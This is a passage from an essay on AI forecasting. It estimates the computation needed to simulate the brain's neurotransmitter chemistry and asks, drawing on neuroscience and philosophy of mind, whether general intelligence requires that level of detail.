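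Even so, MCell is a tool for small volumes. *MCell4 with BioNetGen* (2024), which introduces the current version, gives its range as nanometres to micrometres in space and microseconds to tens of seconds in time. The dendrites of a single neuron can spread over hundreds of micrometres. *A large scale monte carlo simulator for cellular microphysiology* (2004) describes MCell-K, a parallel version for larger problems that needed more storage and time than one workstation could provide. MCell-K ran on Blue Horizon, an American supercomputer with a peak speed of about 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and its results agreed with those of the ordinary version.

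Researchers who want to model many synapses usually use methods that need less computation. Some have recorded calcium levels in an MCell model of a single axon from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and used them to build a simpler model of when a synapse releases neurotransmitter.

### An estimate for the literal claim

Suppose that a computer did for every synapse in the brain what MCell does for a few. The following estimate of the cost is the author's own:

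10^14 spikes per second × 0.3 releases per spike × 3,000 molecules × 1,000 time steps × 10 to 100 FLOP = 9 × 10^20 to 9 × 10^21 FLOP/s

That is roughly 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP/s. The number of spikes arriving at synapses comes from Carlsmith, who gives a range of 10^13 to 10^15 per second. The release probability is a compromise, because the textbook quoted in Open Philanthropy's notes gives a wide range and no typical value. The figure of 3,000 molecules is also an assumption, a round number for glutamate, the brain's most common excitatory neurotransmitter.

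The thousand time steps last one microsecond each, or one millisecond in total. We can check both durations with Dittrich's formula. If glutamate has a diffusion coefficient of 0.3 square micrometres per millisecond, a plausible value for the narrow gap between cells, an average molecule is about a micrometre from its starting point after a millisecond. Synapses are only 0.2 to 0.5 micrometres across, so most of the neurotransmitter has left by then. However, a molecule moves about 39 nanometres on average in a single microsecond, which is nearly twice the width of the gap. A careful modeller might therefore want ten times as many steps, each a tenth of a microsecond long.

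For the last factor, 10 FLOP are barely enough to draw a random distance and direction and add them to the molecule's position. With 100, there is some room to check whether the molecule has hit anything, though a finely detailed membrane could require more.

Because the estimate is a simple product, it changes in proportion to each input:

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Effect on the result |
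|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes arriving per second | 10^14 | 10^13 to 10^15 | Ten times lower or higher |
| Release probability | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Three times lower or higher |
| Molecules per vesicle | 3,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | About three times lower or higher |
| Time steps per release | 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Up to ten times higher |
| FLOP per molecule per step | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 | Already in the result |

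The total would be 10^19 FLOP/s with every input at its lowest and nearly 10^25 FLOP/s with every input at its highest. The errors are unlikely to all run in the same direction, but the estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of ten either way.

In the spike-counting estimate, each spike that arrives at a synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Tracking the molecules takes about 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP per spike, averaged over the spikes that release neurotransmitter and those that don't. So if Humbali's claim were literally true, passing a signal across a synapse would take between a hundred thousand and a hundred million times as much computation.

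Under the weaker reading of his claim, the program would track only the amount of neurotransmitter at each active synapse, so the factor of 3,000 would not apply. At the same 10 to 100 FLOP per step, it would need about 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is just above the top of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain.

Both estimates leave out dopamine and some other neurotransmitters that spread further and last longer than glutamate, although far fewer neurons release them. A complete model would also have to track the calcium that triggers each release and the proteins that clear the neurotransmitter away. The largest omission is stored neurotransmitter. If each of 10^14 synapses holds 200 vesicles, the brain contains about 6 × 10^19 stored molecules, and simulating the movement of all of them every microsecond would take about 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP/s. There is little reason to do this,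 because a molecule inside a vesicle has no effect on the next cell until it is released.

### Why the estimate is so far below 10^43

Most of the difference comes from which molecules the program follows. In the estimate above, synapses release about 10^17 neurotransmitter molecules per second and the program tracks each for a millisecond, so it follows about 10^14 at any moment. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 10 has 10^25 molecules, which is 10^11 times as many. Nearly all of those must be water, which makes up about three-quarters of the brain. Their time steps are also a billion times shorter than the microsecond used above, which adds a factor of 10^9, and they allow 1,000 FLOP per step instead of the 10 to 100 assumed above. Together these factors come to 10^21 or 10^22, which accounts for the whole gap.

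Anyone who cites 10^43 in support of Humbali is therefore mostly counting the computation needed to simulate water. Following the neurotransmitter molecules alone takes less computation than level 6, which needs 10^25, even though level 6 tracks only concentrations. Level 6 needs more because it covers a hundred substances in every compartment of every cell and updates them 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything has changed. The estimate for neurotransmitter molecules includes computation only where a synapse has just released some, much as Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives.

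### How it compares with the AI clusters of 2026

According to Open Philanthropy's notes from 2020, Michael Frank, who works on energy-efficient computing, projected that a computer performing 10^21 FLOP/s in 2030 would need more than a gigawatt of power, about as much as the Hoover Dam generates. AI companies have since built gigawatt-scale data centres. A current top-end AI chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so 400,000 of them would reach 10^21 FLOP/s. The largest clusters of 2026 contain several hundred thousand chips.

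In theory, one of these clusters could follow every released neurotransmitter molecule in a human brain in real time at the low end of the estimate, and at a tenth of that speed at the high end. An actual program would run more slowly, because AI chips approach their peak speed when they multiply large tables of numbers, whereas a simulation of colliding molecules keeps branching and fetching scattered data. If the program reached only a hundredth of peak speed, simulating one second of brain activity would take between two and seventeen minutes.

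Memory would be tight but not hopeless. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 31 bytes per molecule, so 10^14 moving molecules would need about 3,000 terabytes, while 400,000 chips with 190 gigabytes each have 76,000 terabytes. Storing the shapes of the synapses could take more memory. At a kilobyte each, 10^14 synapses would need 100,000 terabytes, more than the chips have.

Markram's figure of 4 × 10^29 is about 400 million times what such a cluster can do, and 10^43 is 10^22 times the cluster's capacity. Even assuming the faster of their two hardware trends, Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect a million dollars to buy a computer capable of level 10 before 2111.

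The estimates above are for running a chemical simulation that already has the right contents. Learning those contents over thirty simulated years would take 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP, or between thirty and three hundred years on a cluster running at a full 10^21 FLOP/s. Copying an adult brain would avoid the wait, but it would first require measuring the state of every synapse in that brain, which no existing scanner can do.

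## What can a single known example of general intelligence prove?

A neurotransmitter-level simulation would take a lot of computation, but that matters to a forecast only if general intelligence requires such a simulation. Humbali's evidence that it might is that the brain exists and we know of nothing else like it. The brain's existence shows that general intelligence is possible, but a single example is much weaker evidence about what general intelligence requires.

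### Counting the bricks in the only bridge

Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference. Suppose you want to build one across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If you count 100,000 bricks in it, you know that 100,000 are enough, provided you can work out how to put them together. You don't know whether 50,000 would be enough, because studying one bridge doesn't show you the fewest bricks a bridge needs.

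Brains do not run on computer arithmetic, so Carlsmith adds a version of the bridge analogy in which the old bridge is made of steel. Asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to it makes little sense until someone says what the new bridge is for, because crossing the river takes a different number of bricks from replicating every steel rivet. Carlsmith therefore separates the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method from the computation needed to perform them in a brain-like way, or by a method people could actually find.

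Let m be the least computation a program needs to be generally intelligent, and C the computation a neurotransmitter-level simulation takes. If that simulation would be generally intelligent, then m ≤ C. Humbali's argument requires m ≥ C. Studying the brain can't establish that m ≥ C, because this is a claim about every other program anyone could write.

The brain has many properties besides its chemistry. It uses about 20 watts, for instance, and in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* Eliezer asks whether an artificial intelligence must therefore use about 20 watts too, which nobody believes. He is attacking forecasts that equate the brain's computation with a computer's, but the point applies equally to Humbali's argument. With only one example, we can't tell which of its properties intelligence depends on.

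Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposes in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* that any method of counting the brain's computation should also give the right answer for a computer whose speed we already know. For a V100 chip, it should give about 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting the FLOP needed to simulate each of the chip's transistors would give a far higher figure, although a second V100 could do the same work without simulating any transistors. Someone who had seen only one V100, and didn't know how it worked, could make Humbali's argument about its transistors almost word for word.

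Christiano nevertheless has a good reason to think that the brain is evidence about the minimum computation required. People can do so many different tasks that, for at least one of them, on some inputs, he expects the brain's method to be within an order of magnitude or two of the most efficient one possible and to use a large share of the brain's resources. He compares the brain to a 1960s computer, which was slow but probably ran many programs, such as those for sorting lists, that were close to the best anyone could write. If he is right, no machine could match people at every task with much less computation than the brain performs.

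If so, the old bridge would be a better guide than Carlsmith's analogy suggests, though Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. It would still do little to support Humbali's argument, because the minimum would depend on the computation that the brain's own methods require, and Christiano's check excludes the extra computation needed to imitate the underlying physics. A machine could also be generally intelligent without matching brains on the few tasks at which they are almost unbeatable.

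### Birds and aircraft

In the 1890s, birds proved that objects heavier than air could fly, but engineers understood them badly. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic of the time correctly listing the features of bird flight that flying machines lacked and, as it turned out, did not need. The machines did not flap, and nobody knew how to reproduce the way air passes between feathers or how a bird senses small eddies and corrects for them.

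Kokotajlo attributes the brain's complexity to evolution's tendency to produce intricate designs even where a simple one would serve an engineer. A bigger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous, so evolution would favour specialised tricks that get more ability out of a small one, even if a simple design ten times the size could do as much. Some of the intricacy may have nothing to do with ability and instead keep the animal interested in reproducing. He concludes that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about how hard it is to build advanced AI. Anyone who thinks a feature of the brain is an obstacle has to show that AI needs it and that engineers will not soon find a way to supply it, and Humbali shows neither.

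However, one rough measurement of birds, the power of their muscles relative to weight, was a fairly good guide to when people would fly. Most of the fine detail was irrelevant. Kokotajlo suspected that the main obstacle to flight had been the power of engines relative to their weight, and had an assistant collect figures for historical engines. The data are incomplete, and many of the figures for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive, but they show engines catching up with bird muscle around the time the Wright brothers flew in 1903. If brains are similar, their overall computing power might be informative even though their chemistry is not.

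Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence and says someone should check whether flight is typical of attempts to build what nature has already built. Another reason for caution is that insects and bats also fly, so anyone could see that flight didn't require feathers, whereas human intelligence has no such independent second case. Aeroplanes also can't do everything birds do, such as land on a branch or catch a fly. Since general intelligence is a matter of breadth, the fairer comparison might be a machine that can do everything a bird can do in the air. And because aeroplanes use energy much less efficiently than birds, they show that a different design can work but not that it will be more efficient. An AI that ignored neurotransmitters could still need more computation than the brain does.

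### Copying a person

Eliezer sensibly concedes that uploading a particular person might require simulating neurotransmitters. If you copy a brain without understanding it, any departure from the original might lose a memory or alter the person's character, so the safest policy is to keep everything. Similarly, a forger has to reproduce the pressure and wobble of a signature, while someone who only wants to write the name legibly can ignore both.

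Building something intelligent does not require continuity with a particular person. Carlsmith leaves both this continuity and consciousness out of his definition of task performance because, for his purpose, it matters only whether a system turns inputs into the right outputs.

Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2023 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to reproduce the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Humbali raises this claim only as a possibility and draws a different conclusion from it. Landgrebe and Smith think artificial general intelligence is impossible, not just expensive, because nobody can model so complex a system accurately enough.

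In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport argues that there is no generic brain to copy, so a copy would have to be of a particular person's brain. Human intelligence varies, and a machine only has to fall within its range. Rapaport also distinguishes a program that gives the same outputs as a person from one that reaches them by the same procedure. Many AI researchers want only the same outputs. Landgrebe and Smith object that we can't explain which cells and molecules produce a given memory, but Rapaport sees no reason why building an AI would require that explanation.

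General intelligence can't depend on one exact arrangement of molecules, because no two brains have the same synapses in the same states, and even a single brain changes from day to day, yet all these brains are generally intelligent. But they all use neurotransmitters, so we can't tell from their differences whether some chemical process of that kind is necessary, even if its details can vary between people.

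### One function, different materials

Philosophers have argued about a similar question since the 1960s. Some then held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, as water is H2O. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their brains are so different that they are unlikely to share one physical and chemical state that occurs whenever any of them is in pain. Silicon robots and Martians made of slime might conceivably feel pain as well. If several kinds of physical state can each be pain, which philosophers call multiple realisability, then pain is not identical to any one of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in people and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees.

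Most philosophers of mind long accepted Putnam's view, but it has serious critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that his supporters compare mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Supporters treat hunger in a person and hunger in an octopus as the same mental state, but treat small differences in anatomy as enough to make two brain states different. Bechtel and Mundale say that mental and physical types match up when both are described at the same level of detail. They add that neuroscientists have learned much of what they know about human vision by studying monkeys, which would hardly have worked if each species processed vision in its own way.

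Lawrence Shapiro makes a related point about corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two ways of removing a cork, because the choice of metal doesn't affect how they do it. If two devices do work in very different ways, little may be true of both except that they remove corks. Polger and Shapiro (2016) developed these doubts into a book arguing that multiple realisation is less common in the cognitive sciences than philosophers had assumed.

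Experimenters redirected ferrets' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. It is disputed whether this shows two kinds of tissue performing the same function, because the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and their hearing region had developed some of the anatomy of a normal visual region.

The philosopher Rosa Cao's argument is more directly useful to Humbali. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) points out that a function limits what can perform it. Neuroscientists have found that the brain does much more than send all-or-nothing electrical signals, and the more of this activity that matters to a mental function, the fewer other physical systems could perform it. Putnam's bet on multiple realisation therefore looks less likely to be right than it did in 1967.

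How much this threatens AI depends on how much detail the description of the function includes. Few mechanisms may reproduce human memory, including its patterns of forgetting and its sensitivity to mood, but many will be able to remember what a job requires. The tasks that people can do are a coarse description of general intelligence, and Shapiro could fairly say that systems able to do them may have little else in common. That would disappoint a psychologist looking for laws that cover all such systems, but it wouldn't matter to a forecaster who wants to know when computers will be able to do those tasks.

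Most of the critics' evidence also comes from comparing animals with one another. As the philosopher John Bickle has emphasised, fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of chemical signals inside their cells to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. When experimenters altered one protein in the chain, the animals could still learn but couldn't retain what they learned, so the chemistry is necessary for lasting memory in those animals. But they inherited it from common ancestors, so its presence in all of them is weak evidence about what a machine, which has no ancestors, would need.

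Even if Putnam was entirely right, the argument from different materials does not refute Humbali, who already allows that a silicon computer could be intelligent as long as it goes through the brain's chemical steps. To contradict him, one has to show that the steps can differ as well as the material. Putnam adopted that stronger claim in 1988, when he argued that two systems could share a mental state without being in the same computational state. By then he was using multiple realisation against functionalism, the theory of mind it had helped to support.

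### Was evolution likely to find the only design?

One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue answered its exercise of refuting Humbali with an argument about how evolution searches. Evolution improves a design by making small changes to what already exists, and it had relatively little time between our last clearly unintelligent ancestor and modern humans. When a search like this covers a vast number of possible designs with many separate peaks of quality, it usually stops far from the best one. The brain's way of being intelligent is therefore unlikely to be the best, and if a better one exists, the brain's can't be the only one. The reader added that evolution would be very unlikely to have found a design for intelligence so quickly unless there were many to find.

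This is a promising argument, but the step from "not the best" to "not the only one" depends on what "best" means. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, and many insects and bacteria do better than humans by that measure without being intelligent. To show that the brain isn't the only possible design, the better design must itself be generally intelligent and must beat the brain at something like computation per task. A brief search for reproductive success doesn't guarantee that such a design exists, and to assume that one does is to assume most of what Humbali disputes.

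Showing that several intelligent designs exist would not be enough either. They might all be variations on the brain that depend on its chemistry in the same way. Designs that work without that chemistry might also exist, but engineers might be unable to find them. The reader expected AI researchers to come across such designs but gave no separate reason to expect this.

The speed at which evolution produced intelligence is weaker evidence than it looks, because only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose. Even if only one planet in a trillion produced intelligence, its inhabitants would still see that evolution had succeeded there. Evolution also built on nerve cells that already used neurotransmitters, so its success is mostly evidence about designs of that kind.

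That last fact supplies a better argument against Humbali than the reader's own. Let N be the hypothesis that general intelligence requires neurotransmitters, real or simulated. Finding that the one intelligent species uses them should change the odds of N as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance that an evolved brain uses them if N is true ÷ chance that it uses them if N is false)

The chance is 1 if N is true and still close to 1 if N is false, because our ancestors' nerve cells were signalling with these chemicals long before any of them could reason. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds hardly change. Kokotajlo makes the same point about the brain's complexity when he says that his own brain would look just as it does even if AI required only a simple, larger network. The existence of the brain, which is the only evidence Humbali cites, therefore gives us almost no reason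 to believe N, though this doesn't show that N is false.

### Does the brain show that a computer could be intelligent?

The same caution about single examples applies to the optimists' argument. The brain's existence shows that brains are possible, but it does not strictly prove that software running on a computer can be intelligent, just as the existence of waterfalls does not prove that a computer can make things wet. Some sceptics reject the existence proof for this reason, and they are right that it is incomplete. Even Yudkowsky's Eliezer, who says the problem must be solvable in principle because human brains solve it, describes the eventual arrival of artificial general intelligence as the way to bet rather than a logical necessity.

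The missing premise is that physical processes produce everything the brain does, and that a computer can simulate those processes closely enough to give outputs of the same quality. Carlsmith assumes, without defending it, that sufficiently powerful computers can perform the brain's tasks. He says the assumption is widely shared among scientists and others, and names several people who dispute it, including Penrose.

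A simulated calculator gives real answers, so the fact that a simulated waterfall produces no water is a poor guide to whether a simulation can be intelligent. Rapaport thinks cognition is like calculation in this respect, since it consists of handling information. That may or may not be true of consciousness, but task performance consists of inputs and outputs by definition.

A harder objection concerns accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith expect any approximate model of the brain to diverge from the brain's actual behaviour exponentially fast. Simulations of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, also diverge from the real thing, because tiny errors in the starting position grow. But a simulated double pendulum still swings the way double pendulums do, and a simulated brain could likewise choose different words from the original and still talk sense. Real brains also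 tolerate a good deal of randomness, since whether a spike releases any neurotransmitter is partly a matter of chance.

Rapaport adds that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that present mathematics can't model the brain fully. They cite Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but offer no comparable proof of their own. He also doubts that intelligence needs a perfect model of anything. People get by with partial and often mistaken models of the world, and might be unable to act if they had to take in all of it.

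None of these replies proves the premise, though it seems much more likely than not. If it is true, a simulation that reproduced all the relevant physics of the brain would be generally intelligent, and the computation it used would be an upper limit on what general intelligence requires. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for tracking every molecule puts that limit at 10^43 FLOP/s. The limit falls each time someone shows that a coarser simulation would preserve the brain's abilities. Humbali needs the premise as much as the optimists do, because without it his own chemical simulation might not be intelligent either. But to show that general intelligence requires that much detail, he needs a lower limit, which the premise doesn't supply.

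## Which of the brain's chemical details matter to thinking?

Humbali's argument relies on our not knowing which physical processes the brain's intelligence depends on. Neuroscientists can't list them all, but they have learned something about which ones matter by altering many processes in living tissue, and leaving many out of computer models, to see what changes.

To use their results in a forecast, we need to ask whether each process matters to thinking and whether a program needs much computation to capture its effect. Often only one is true. Caffeine changes how people think by blocking receptors throughout the brain, but a model might represent it with one number, the share of receptors blocked. Following the brain's water molecules would take an enormous amount of computation and would probably add nothing to the model's abilities. Humbali needs a process that matters to thinking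 and that no simpler model can replace.

### Random release

If a synapse has n vesicles ready when a spike arrives, each with the same probability p of emptying into the gap, the binomial distribution gives the chance that exactly k of them do so:

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

If a synapse has five vesicles, each with a 0.3 probability of release, a spike releases 1.5 vesicles on average, and about 17% of spikes release none. A program can imitate this by drawing a random number and looking up the corresponding number of vesicles. Christiano expected this to take little computation, and Carlsmith's upper allowance of 100 FLOP per spike is enough to cover it. Many neural network models leave out the randomness.

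The randomness also makes it unlikely that the exact number of molecules matters. A vesicle holds thousands of them, and the brain works even though synapses often fail to release any vesicles. Carlsmith cites an estimate that synapses have at least 4.7 bits of precision, enough for about 26 distinguishable strengths. Another estimate puts the precision of a neuron's voltage at 6 or 7 bits, or roughly a hundred distinguishable levels. Counting a release of 3,000 molecules exactly would take nearly 12 bits, and noise would hide most of the extra precision.

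The computational neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might still manipulate this randomness in complicated ways. The probability of release does rise and fall with a synapse's recent activity, but a model could handle that by updating p, which takes far less computation than tracking the molecules.

### Predicting when a neuron will fire

The simplest widely used models of a neuron, called integrate-and-fire models, add up incoming signals, let the total leak away over time, and produce a spike when it reaches a threshold. Eugene Izhikevich calculated that simulating one millisecond of a neuron's activity takes 5 to 13 floating-point operations with these models and about 1,200 with the classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which has equations for the opening and closing of ion channels.

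Carlsmith lists about 17 attempts to predict neurons' behaviour with models. In 2005, Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner's improved integrate-and-fire model correctly predicted 96% of the spikes of a much more detailed model to within two milliseconds. Real neurons are harder to predict. When experimenters injected a randomly varying current into neurons, an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, and 82% of those of an interneuron, which has mostly local connections. No model could reach 100% on this test, because a real neuron given the same current twice doesn't fire at exactly the same times.

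Dong Song and colleagues reported a more impressive result in 2007. They recorded spikes entering and leaving part of a rat's hippocampus while the animal performed a memory task. Their model predicted the output spikes from the input spikes, millisecond by millisecond, with about 95% accuracy. It did not represent neurotransmitter release or receptors.

These results are less conclusive than they look. Injecting current into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, where much of the complexity may be. Many experiments use slices of tissue, in which cells receive little of their usual input. When a simple model imitates a detailed one, the detailed one may itself be inaccurate. Carlsmith adds that someone could predict many features of human conversation, such as volume and turn-taking, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. Researchers are also more likely to publish their successes,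 and the neurons they have modelled well may be the easy ones.

Some simplified neuron models leave out too much. Izhikevich argued that the basic integrate-and-fire model can't reproduce even common behaviours of cortical neurons, such as firing more slowly as a stimulus continues. His own two-equation model can, and it doesn't need much more computation. It takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

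### The rhythm of a crab's stomach

A group of about 30 neurons controls the muscles of a crab's stomach. Some of these neurons fire in a fixed, repeating order called the pyloric rhythm. Because neuroscientists know what this circuit does, they can check whether a model of it does the same.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit. They varied synapse strengths and the cells' electrical properties, and found that widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable activity. A later modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, collected model circuits that fire in the same order with similar timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 parameters still varied over more than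 94% of the allowed range.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether real crabs vary as much as the models, and whether a large database of simulations can answer that question. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* points out that neural systems can tolerate some changes and be highly sensitive to others. In the crab model, the rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to the ion channels within each cell, according to *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*.

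The crab results are evidence that a simulation doesn't need to copy exact quantities. They don't show that a circuit could work without its chemical synapses, because every version of the model had them.

The crab also has a chemical process that matters but takes little computation to model. Other parts of its nervous system send the circuit neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of cells. When experimenters cut off this supply, the rhythm slowed and the relative timing of the cells changed (*Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal of Descending Modulatory Inputs*). The model in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* represents neuromodulation by adding one current to the several each cell already has. That may be too simple. Eve Marder, a leading expert on the circuit, told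 Carlsmith that the circuit's mechanisms also allow smooth changes between modes of operation, which most models can't reproduce.

### What drugs show

Most drugs that affect the mind alter the action of neurotransmitters at an enormous number of synapses at once. In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that people on moderate doses can still do most of what most jobs require. He argues that the brain is a signal-processing device, and that such a device must respond to the few physical quantities that carry its signals and be largely unaffected by the rest, or any knock or stray chemical would disrupt it. He calls this decoupling. Hanson wants to know whether brain emulations could replace human workers, so for his purposes an emulation only has to work as well as a brain on mild drugs.

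Millions of people take antidepressants that slow the removal of serotonin from their synapses, and they can still reason. This is strong evidence that thinking doesn't depend on exact amounts of neurotransmitter. But it doesn't show that the brain could do without neurotransmitters, and general anaesthetics, which act largely on neurotransmitter receptors, stop thought altogether. The evidence is also limited because a drug tends to push all the synapses it affects in the same direction, and the brain may compensate for a uniform shift more easily than for a different error at every synapse.

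The writer Tim Lee replied that Hanson had changed his claim. In an earlier interview, Hanson seemed to say that engineers could scan a brain and copy it without understanding it in any detail. If they first have to find out which quantities carry the signals, they need to understand a good deal. Lee has a point, because the drug evidence suggests that most details don't matter but doesn't show which ones do. A 2012 post on the economics website Econlib goes further and calls Hanson's theories of the mind as a signal processor "eccentric tautologies". That may be fair, but the drug evidence doesn't depend on those theories.

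A more serious problem is that evolution can produce devices whose function isn't decoupled from their physical details. In the 1990s, the engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design circuits on a reprogrammable chip, and one of them relied on physical quirks of the chip that a human designer would have tried to avoid. However, that circuit evolved on one chip in steady conditions. Brains have to keep working through growth, fever, injury and changes in diet, so they were under strong selection pressure to be robust.

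### The neuron that needed a deep network

The best evidence for complexity comes from dendrites. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which certain calcium channels allow a dendrite to compute an "exclusive or", responding to one signal or another but not to both together. Researchers had thought this required several layers of neurons. A computer, however, can compute an exclusive or in one step. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* cites a model in which dendritic spikes amount to little more than ANDs and ORs, though it says they probably have other functions too.

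Carlsmith gives a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation, which he credits to Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and deciding whether to fire might take another 10, for a total of 1,010. Suppose the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which adds up its own 100 and applies a 10-FLOP operation to the sum. Combining the results and deciding whether to fire takes 20 more, which brings the total to 1,120. Even with a branch for every input, the total would grow only about elevenfold. But the increase could be much larger if a program had to update every branch each millisecond rather than only when spikes arrive.

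Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, found a much larger requirement. They took a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell, with its branches and ion channels, and fed it random patterns of spikes through 1,278 inputs. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the cell's voltage and output spikes to the millisecond, and a network with seven layers succeeded. ELSC, their research centre at the Hebrew University, reports in *In the Spotlight* that imitating one cell took the equivalent of 600 to 900 of the simple units used in artificial networks.

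Most of the difficulty in imitating the model cell came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it. NMDA receptors respond to glutamate, but at the cell's resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks their channels. Current flows only if glutamate has bound to the receptor and the voltage nearby has risen far enough to dislodge the magnesium. Two signals that arrive close together can therefore have a much greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, as simulations in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* illustrate. The channels also stay open for a fairly long time, so the cell's response depends on more of its recent past.

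Here, then, is a chemical detail that clearly matters to what a neuron does. Carlsmith worked out how much computation the seven-layer network needs for each millisecond of activity:

- First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million
- Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

That makes about 9 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, or roughly 2 × 10^7 FLOP. Over a second, one cell takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP, so 10^11 cells take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Following every neurotransmitter molecule that the brain's synapses release would take about as much computation.

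Carlsmith did not consider the figure strong evidence, partly because Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might do the same job. They had also set a demanding target, predicting the voltage as well as each spike. And a system that takes a large network to predict can't necessarily do everything the network can. A hurricane, for example, can't run the other programs that run on the supercomputer predicting it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a real neuron directly by teaching it a task that such a network can perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn it.

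Researchers did find a smaller network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that even the original design performed almost as well with four layers as with seven. The seven-layer network processes a stretch of past signals at every step. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of the same cell, ELM, that instead keeps a running record in 10 to 20 memory units, whose contents fade over time much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. A small neural network updates the record every millisecond. A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs that lie close together on the same branch.

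Both versions reached 0.991, the accuracy the earlier researchers had called sufficient, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares them with the earlier network and with an LSTM, a standard network with memory. The figures for the last three models assume that a program uses each parameter, or adjustable number, about once per millisecond.

| Model of the same cell | Parameters | FLOP/s for 10^11 such cells |
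|---|---|---|
| The detailed model itself | – | 10^24 (very rough) |
| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,100 | 2 × 10^18 |

The NMDA receptors matter just as much in the last row as in the second, but capturing their effect takes about a thousandth of the computation in the last row because the researchers found a more suitable way to describe the same cell.

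Even the last figure is 20 times the top of Carlsmith's range, but it is calculated as if every neuron in the brain were a large pyramidal cell. The cortex has only 10 to 20 billion neurons, and most of the others are small cells in the cerebellum with a handful of inputs each. Counting only the cortex gives 2 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But many human pyramidal cells have several times as many synapses as the model has inputs, which would raise the figure.

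Spieler and colleagues also found limits to how far they could simplify the cell. Accuracy dropped considerably when they removed the hidden layer that lets inputs interact, so a model that only adds up its inputs leaves something out. Branch-ELM works only with information about which synapses are neighbours. All of these networks imitate a simulated neuron, so they can't reveal anything about real neurons that the simulation omits.

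### Slower signals, glia and learning

Most of the chemicals that Thagard counted toward the brain's computing power act more slowly than the neurotransmitters at ordinary synapses. Carlsmith compares such processes by speed, spatial precision and how often they happen. A process that is slow, affects many cells at once or happens rarely should usually need less computation to model.

| Process | Speed | Spatial precision | Number or frequency |
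|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropeptide signals | Hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes | Usually groups of cells, sometimes hundreds of micrometres away | Several hundred spikes to release one vesicle |
| Signals from astrocytes, a type of glial cell | Some within about 120 milliseconds, many over seconds | Can respond to a single synapse | Astrocytes are perhaps 20–40% of glia, which are about as numerous as neurons |
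| Changes in synaptic strength | Milliseconds to hours or longer | Single synapses | Possibly at every spike |
| Growth and loss of dendritic spines, where many synapses form | Days to weeks | Single synapses | 3–5% of spines over two weeks in adult mice |

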